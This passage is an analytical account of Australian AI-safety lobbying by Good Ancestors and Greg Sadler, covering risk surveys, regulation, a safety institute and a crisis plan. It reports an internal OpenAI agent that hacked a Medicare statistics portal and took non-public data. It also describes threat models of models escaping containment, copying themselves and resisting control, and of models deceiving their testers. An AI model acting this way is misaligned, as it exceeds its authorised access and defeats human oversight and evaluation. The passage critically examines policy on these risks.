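They blamed part of the danger on Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" attitude. They wrote that "we have no idea what will happen" if developers build AGI, and thought someone might well do so, given hundreds of billions of dollars in annual investment and an open race between the United States and China. They compared this rivalry with the nuclear arms race and wanted Australian diplomats to urge caution on both sides.

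Good Ancestors' submission to Home Affairs had described how loss of control might happen. Developers are building models that are good at AI research, and they plan to give those models large amounts of computing power and have them work towards AGI. A model that improves itself might change its code in ways its developers can't follow. If it then escaped containment, it could copy itself across networks and resist attempts to regain control. Good Ancestors cited Google's AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine as early examples of self-improving systems.

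This argument gives good reason not to be confident that developers will stay in control, because haste produces mistakes and a race discourages any one company from slowing down. It is much less useful for estimating the size of the risk. If nobody knows what would happen after AGI, nobody knows that the chance of losing control is 10–20% rather than 1% or 50%. A program that improves code under supervision, as in the early examples, is also far from one that its makers can't stop. OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026 have made smaller failures of control hard to dismiss, but they don't establish how likely the extreme case is.

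Good Ancestors also overstated its evidence on timing. It wrote that markets forecast AGI during the current term of government, but it cited a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about "weakly general" AI, which is an easier target. The forecast may still prove right, given how fast models have improved.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Good Ancestors helped to review, found that experts' opinions on loss of control vary greatly. Some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Experts in the Australian survey were similarly divided. Nearly a fifth thought moderate or worse harm from loss of control was more likely than not, while at least half put the chance at 20% or lower.

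There isn't yet enough experience to show which expert estimates of AI risk are right. A comparison published by the University of Queensland (2026) puts expert assessments of AI risk at 4,000 to 30,000 times the risk of commercial flying. Only the flying figure is based on a record of past accidents.

### The comparison with pandemics

Sadler and the co-author also claimed that, by British standards, losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The British register gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years and a catastrophic impact. Loss of control, at 10–20% with a catastrophic median impact, falls into the same box on the chart. The UK government kept both pandemic scores the following year, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

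The "catastrophic" severity band is very wide, covering everything above 1,000 deaths. A British planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) assumes that a severe pandemic would make half the population ill and kill about 840,000 people. Under the same assumptions, about 340,000 of Australia's roughly 27 million people would die. An expert who thought loss of control might kill 2,000 Australians would have chosen the same band as one who thought it might kill 340,000.

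The likelihoods aren't comparable either, because the British figure is the chance of that whole pandemic scenario, while the Australian figure is the chance that loss of control causes at least $20 million in damage or about nine deaths. A fair comparison would need the experts' estimate of the chance that loss of control kills a stated, very large number of people, which Good Ancestors did not report.

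The expected number of deaths depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how many people a catastrophe would kill. If there were a 10% chance within five years of a catastrophe that killed 1,000 Australians, the expected toll would be 20 deaths a year, the same as Good Ancestors calculated for heatwaves in 2023. If the catastrophe killed 340,000, the expected toll would be 6,800 a year.

The article also placed all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport. But British officials estimate malicious risks over two years, while the survey used a five-year period. At a steady rate, a 10% chance over two years becomes about 23% over five, so the longer period explains part of the apparent difference.

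The British government itself doesn't plot AI on the chart. Officials class it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing pressure rather than a sudden event, and assess it by a separate method. The minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a different government register, devoted to AI, includes loss-of-control scenarios. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many experts take the possibility seriously. Sadler can fairly cite Britain as a government that plans for loss of control, but it has not publicly ranked that risk alongside pandemics.

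### Who is responsible for general-purpose AI?

Sadler's most practical claim is about regulation and doesn't depend on these estimates. The Therapeutic Goods Administration can deal with AI in medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aircraft, but no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help with medicine, fraud and weapons. Sadler wanted legal duties on developers, because they are often the only people who can fix the problem. Sadler compared making Australian businesses responsible for the faults of a model they bought to asking drivers to install their own airbags.

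The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended a pause on "mandatory guardrails" in its August interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The government had proposed these guardrails in 2024 to require testing, risk planning and transparency in high-risk AI. The Commission wanted agencies to first review whether existing laws already cover each harm (a "gap analysis"). If they didn't, the government should try to amend them or pass a law that applies whatever the technology, and make rules specific to AI only as a last resort.

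The commission thought AI could raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and worried that unclear or duplicated rules would make firms hold back. In its final report of December 2025, it gave three objections to the guardrails:

- They ignored what existing laws, or new laws that apply to any technology, could do.
- They might treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, including everyday tools such as ChatGPT.
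- They regulated processes such as testing and did not directly prevent harm.

The objection about duplication is strong for a bank or a hospital, which already has a regulator, but weaker for the models themselves. If each agency reviews only its own laws, a danger that none of those laws cover may never come up. The Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, argued separately that the commission had failed to distinguish advanced AI from the credit-scoring and marketing software that firms have used for decades. It thought advanced systems change too unpredictably for the usual regulatory approach.

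The commission's example of a justified exception resembles Sadler's airbag example. Australia sets design rules for imported cars because officials decided that general laws wouldn't deal well enough with defects. The dispute is partly about whether an AI model is like a car, with faults that its maker should find before sale, or more like an ordinary tool whose dangers depend on the user. Experts in the larger survey leaned towards Sadler's view. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governing bodies and developers of general-purpose AI.

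Australians for AI Safety presented the stress test as an answer to the call for a gap analysis, but it was at best a beginning. The commission's model was a review in which the medicines regulator identified definitions in its legislation that might need changing. A poll that finds existing measures inadequate can help officials see where to look, but they would still have to work out which laws fail and what to replace them with.

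In August, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised to examine whether existing legislation was enough or Australia needed "one overarching bill", AAP reported in *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws. Regulators kept responsibility for AI in their own fields, and the government no longer treated the guardrails as its first response. The commission welcomed the change.

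But the government also granted Sadler's main request from April, an AI Safety Institute, which it had announced in November with $29.9 million in funding. Under the plan in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute will study "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, as well as harms to people who encounter AI in use. Regulators will report gaps in the law to the institute. Home Affairs will lead on AI and national security, and security agencies will work with foreign partners on the prospect of AGI.

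The Australian AI Safety Institute only partly answers the claim that no one is responsible. Startup Daily reported that it has only guidance and advisory powers, so it can find a dangerous capability but can't order the developer to act. Its funding is also modest. If the $29.9 million had to last four years, it would come to about $7.5 million a year, just under the $8 million to $50 million a year that Good Ancestors had proposed. Singapore spends about $11 million a year on its institute, according to ADM+S. In a Good Ancestors poll of 139 professionals, reported in Cyber Daily's *Experts excited by Australian AI Safety Institute opportunities* (2026), many welcomed the new institute but warned that red tape could drive away the specialists it needs.

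Lawyers were divided over the plan. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie University praised its reliance on gap analysis because AI has so many uses. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* countered that AI systems are often too opaque for existing law to settle who is liable, and that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases. The government has said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary, but it set no test for when that would be.

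## Taking the case to politicians and the public, 2025 to 2026

While the government was deciding what to put in the National AI Plan, Good Ancestors was in regular contact with ministers' staff, mainly in the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. In August 2026 the industry department (DISR) released some of the correspondence under freedom of information law. The emails show what the charity told the government, but officials blacked out the senders' names, so it is unclear which, if any, Sadler wrote.

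### Airbags, aircraft and a robot vacuum cleaner

In July 2025 a minister evidently asked what Australia could do about AI apart from regulating it. Good Ancestors replied the same day that Australia could "invent the airbags and crumple zones of AI". It argued that companies will want someone other than their AI supplier to check a model, and that a safety institute would help the market for such checks grow. It also argued that Australia was not powerless, because the country is already seen as a leader in car, drug and aviation safety.

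The same email outlined an AI Act that would oblige developers, and businesses that use AI, to follow best-practice safety standards. The minister or a regulator would set the standards separately and could update them without going back to parliament. Australia's design rules for cars work roughly this way. The charity hoped that countries with matching rules might eventually agree on an AI version of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind the common rules of civil aviation.

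This is a sensible way to write a law about something that changes quickly, but it depends on there being good standards to adopt. AI testing is far less mature than crash testing. Good Ancestors itself later told politicians that models can sometimes recognise a test and deceive the people running it, a problem that crash testing doesn't have.

The charity was careful to present itself as supportive of AI. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan that week, Good Ancestors pointed out that the plan included safety measures, such as enforced DNA screening, alongside its headline deregulation. It suggested that Australia could adopt a narrative of "accelerating safety rather than blocking AI progress".

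It was less careful with its own survey. In an August email, it told the office that nearly three-quarters of experts thought it "likely" that AI agents would cause 9 to 40 deaths, or $20 million to $200 million in costs, each year. But the survey's 71% figure covered only unreliable agents, over five years. It had combined that figure with a separate answer about severity to produce an annual death toll that the experts hadn't forecast.

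By October, Good Ancestors was frustrated with officials. The Treasury had just finished a review of AI and consumer law that used a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture as its worked example of an AI risk. The charity took this as a sign that public servants still didn't appreciate what AI could do, though a household appliance is a natural example in a review of consumer law.

### The demonstration in Parliament House

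On 5 November 2025, Good Ancestors held a breakfast session in a committee room at Parliament House with CivAI, an American group that gives live demonstrations of AI. Guests were invited to a hands-on look at AI misuse, and according to a later email, one scenario involved biological weapons. The minister attended and, according to Good Ancestors, was keen to hear more from the charity while the government was still developing the National AI Plan.

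A demonstration like this can correct an official who thinks of AI as a vacuum cleaner, but it can't measure how much the AI adds, because the presenters choose the cases and nobody in the room has to do the laboratory work. Twelve days later, Good Ancestors called the newly disclosed Claude espionage campaign "very similar" to the bioweapons scenario. This blurred the difference between them, since hackers had carried out the espionage, whereas the attack presented at the breakfast was hypothetical.

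In the same email, Good Ancestors noted that Anthropic had disclosed the espionage campaign voluntarily and that no Australian rule would have required it to. Nobody had settled what standard of care a reasonable AI company owes, or whether it must check who its customers are. Good Ancestors asked for the plan to include accident and incident reporting.

The charity got another meeting within days and used it to press for DNA screening, which it described as "very achievable and free". The finished plan mentioned a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology, which delighted the charity. It had already heard in November that Home Affairs had convened such a group, so its lobbying probably didn't start the work, though it may have helped get the work mentioned in the plan.

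Charlton's office also initiated contact. On 24 November someone there asked for a call, and within three hours Good Ancestors had sent a quotable statement praising a new AI Safety Institute. It opened with the claim that Australia's handling of frontier AI would determine its prosperity and security. In Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*, Sadler, as a spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, welcomed the institute in nearly the same terms. The praise was no doubt sincere, since he had campaigned for an institute for months, but readers of the story had no way of knowing that the charity had supplied such a statement to the minister's office.

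In February 2026 Good Ancestors offered to brief every MP and senator on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which it had contributed. The charity's summary covered biological and cyber misuse, models that recognise when they are being tested, and how much more developers know about their systems than governments do. It reported that experts disagree about loss of control, and that those who take the danger seriously think it could even end in human extinction. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the charity offered to "fill this gap" with its own, beginning with DNA screening. An MP who took up the offer would have needed to distinguish the scientists' findings from the charity's lobbying.

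### Siding with the AI companies on copyright

In March 2026, before a visit by Anthropic, Good Ancestors wrote a two-page brief for politicians and journalists about Australian copyright law, which was deterring AI companies from training models in the country. The brief suggested a deal that would require some copyright exemption for training. The covering email called this "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us", because the charity normally wants more regulation of the industry, but said the companies had the stronger arguments if someone dealt with the main risks.

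By May it had a detailed proposal under which companies would pay for a permit to train models in Australia, let creators opt out, and meet the government's expectations for data centres. A separate public fund would pay Australian creators, based on the scheme that compensates authors when libraries lend their books.

When someone questioned the idea in June, the charity answered that it was "the opposite" of an exemption, because an exemption would let companies train without obligations. That overstates the difference. Permit holders would be free of copyright restrictions on their training, so the scheme is an exemption with a price and conditions. The episode suggests that Good Ancestors does not oppose AI development as such. It also gave the charity something to offer an industry it wanted to see regulated.

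### The call for a crisis plan

Eleven days after the briefing offer, Sadler and Emily Grundy published *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) in The Strategist. They defined an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security involving a frontier AI system. They added a third kind of crisis, the unforeseen incident, to misuse and loss of control. For example, a hidden flaw might turn up in an agent used by thousands of businesses, or automated systems might react to one another and spread a small fault.

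Sadler and Grundy cited China as their precedent. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and Chinese guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. They wrote that no other country had a national plan of this kind. They didn't discuss how well the Chinese arrangements work, and the plan's mention of AI security may mean little by itself.

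Australia's National AI Plan had promised to handle AI incidents within the existing crisis framework, which assigns each type of hazard to a minister and a department. AI isn't one of those types, and the closest is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. Sadler and Grundy objected that a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon hasn't breached any systems or data, and that a model that copies itself and evades its operators is dangerous because of its own behaviour. If officials treated either as a cyber incident, they might call in the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

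The second example is more persuasive than the first. If a terrorist released a virus, health and counter-terrorism officials would take charge wherever the instructions for making it came from. The new task would be to reach the AI developer quickly, find out what the attacker had learned from the model, and stop anyone else from getting the same information from it. The example supports keeping emergency contacts at AI developers more than it supports creating a new category of disaster.

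Much of the article is in fact about telephone numbers. Sadler and Grundy wanted the government to:

- get to know AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts before an emergency, through the networks it already uses for critical infrastructure;
- settle in advance who can ask a company to restrict a model, pause a service or cut off computing power, and what else would stop working as a result;
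- set up lines to other countries, especially the United States, where many of the companies are;
- rehearse all of this in national exercises;
- review whether critical infrastructure law covers the large computing facilities that run frontier AI.

Good Ancestors guessed in 2023 that such a plan would cost under $1 million a year. At that price, it would be worthwhile even if the chance of needing it were small.

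### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Four months later an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

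OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
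|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring by the developer |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute knew | 9 days | Contacts agreed in advance |

The middle row supports the request for incident reporting that Good Ancestors made the previous November. The last row supports the crisis plan, because one of the world's largest AI companies apparently had no better way to reach the Australian government than a public inbox. Neither reform would have done much to shorten the first and longest delay, because the company hadn't yet noticed the incident and so couldn't report it.

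The breach does little to support the claim that cyber arrangements don't fit. An intruder read files without authorization, which is a loss of confidentiality, and cybersecurity staff confirmed the weakness and worked to fix it. But only OpenAI could tell them what the agent had been asked to do and whether others like it were still running, which is closer to the problem Sadler and Grundy described.

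The Medicare breach is better evidence for a milder warning that Good Ancestors had already given. Its 2025 survey described an "unauthorised" action using the example of an agent that breaks into a confidential database while researching a market, and the Medicare agent did almost exactly this. But no reported harm comes near the survey's threshold of nine deaths or $20 million. The agent also did not resist being stopped, because nobody knew what it was doing and so nobody tried to stop it. The harder cases in the crisis article, a model that copies itself or one that helps to start an epidemic, have not been tested.

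### The government turns to mandatory rules

The government had begun to act before it knew about the breach. It set up an Office of AI on 15 July 2026 to design and legislate a national standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Computer Weekly reported that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, compared the moment to Australia's coordinated approach to civil aviation in the 1920s. Good Ancestors had used aviation as a model a year earlier, but the comparison is common, and the released emails show no link between the two.

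The July agenda had little to do with catastrophe. The new office's stated priorities were energy and water for data centres, copyright, and investment. Consumer priorities followed on 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department describes these as a duty of care for digital companies, stronger privacy law, safety at work, and protection from practices such as surveillance-based pricing. Charlton has called frontier risk a "second horizon" of AI safety, separate from everyday harms of the kind these priorities address.

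The second became prominent after the breach. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with "significant penalties" for those that break the rules. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, they would also have to conduct risk assessments. Covering development matters because the Medicare agent was an internal system, which a rule limited to released products would have missed.

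Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was that the government consider compulsory, "time-bound" reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny. Misaligned behaviour need not involve a break-in, so the recommendation covers some of the cases that Sadler and Grundy thought a cyber framework would miss. The government still described the breach as an "AI-driven cyber incident", and cyber agencies helped run the review alongside the AI Safety Institute.

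These plans come close to the legal duties on developers that Sadler asked for in 2025. They are not yet law, and the government expects to legislate in 2027. A regulator that supervises companies will also have little control over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The breach opened the kind of "policy window" that Good Ancestors waits for. It is hard to say how much the charity's preparation mattered, because an agent hacking a health website would have put pressure on any government. Sadler has made no known statement on the November proposals, and it isn't clear from his earlier requests whether he thinks this version goes far enough.

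### What each audience heard

In January 2026 Sadler also discussed existential risks from AI on *Burning Platforms*, a podcast from the think tank Per Capita, with a panel that included Lizzie O'Shea, the chair of Digital Rights Watch. The notes to Per Capita's *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026) describe the danger as "not just AGI" and list other topics including the chatbot Grok's misbehaviour and ChatGPT's move into health. They don't record which examples Sadler used or whether anyone on the panel disagreed, so his articles are a better guide to what he told the public.

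The articles and the emails describe the same dangers. Good Ancestors was open with politicians about its more alarming beliefs, telling them about bioweapons over breakfast and about extinction in an offer of a briefing. The July 2025 email and the September article both use the airbag comparison.

The articles describe the threat at length, including a cyberweapon like Stuxnet being developed in days, tens of thousands of people able to make a pathogen, and a loss of control comparable to a pandemic. The emails move quickly to something a minister could do, preferably soon and at no cost, and sometimes include a sentence for the minister to use. The description of China also changed, from a competitor in a dangerous race in September 2025 to the country with the better emergency plan by February 2026. The second description is a clever way to embarrass readers of a national security website,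 though both can be true.

Sadler's choice of sources changed more over time than between audiences. In 2024 he relied on individual experiments, some of which were too weak to support his claims. From 2025 he and the charity Good Ancestors mostly cited official risk registers, government plans and the international report, along with a survey the charity ran. These sources are safer, but the charity also contributed to the international report, so the report and the survey are less independent of it than a politician may realise.

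Politicians got a more balanced account of loss of control than readers of the crisis plan article did. The February email told politicians that some experts find the idea implausible. The article, published the same month, said that a model might copy itself and resist being shut down, but did not mention that experts disagree about whether this could happen.
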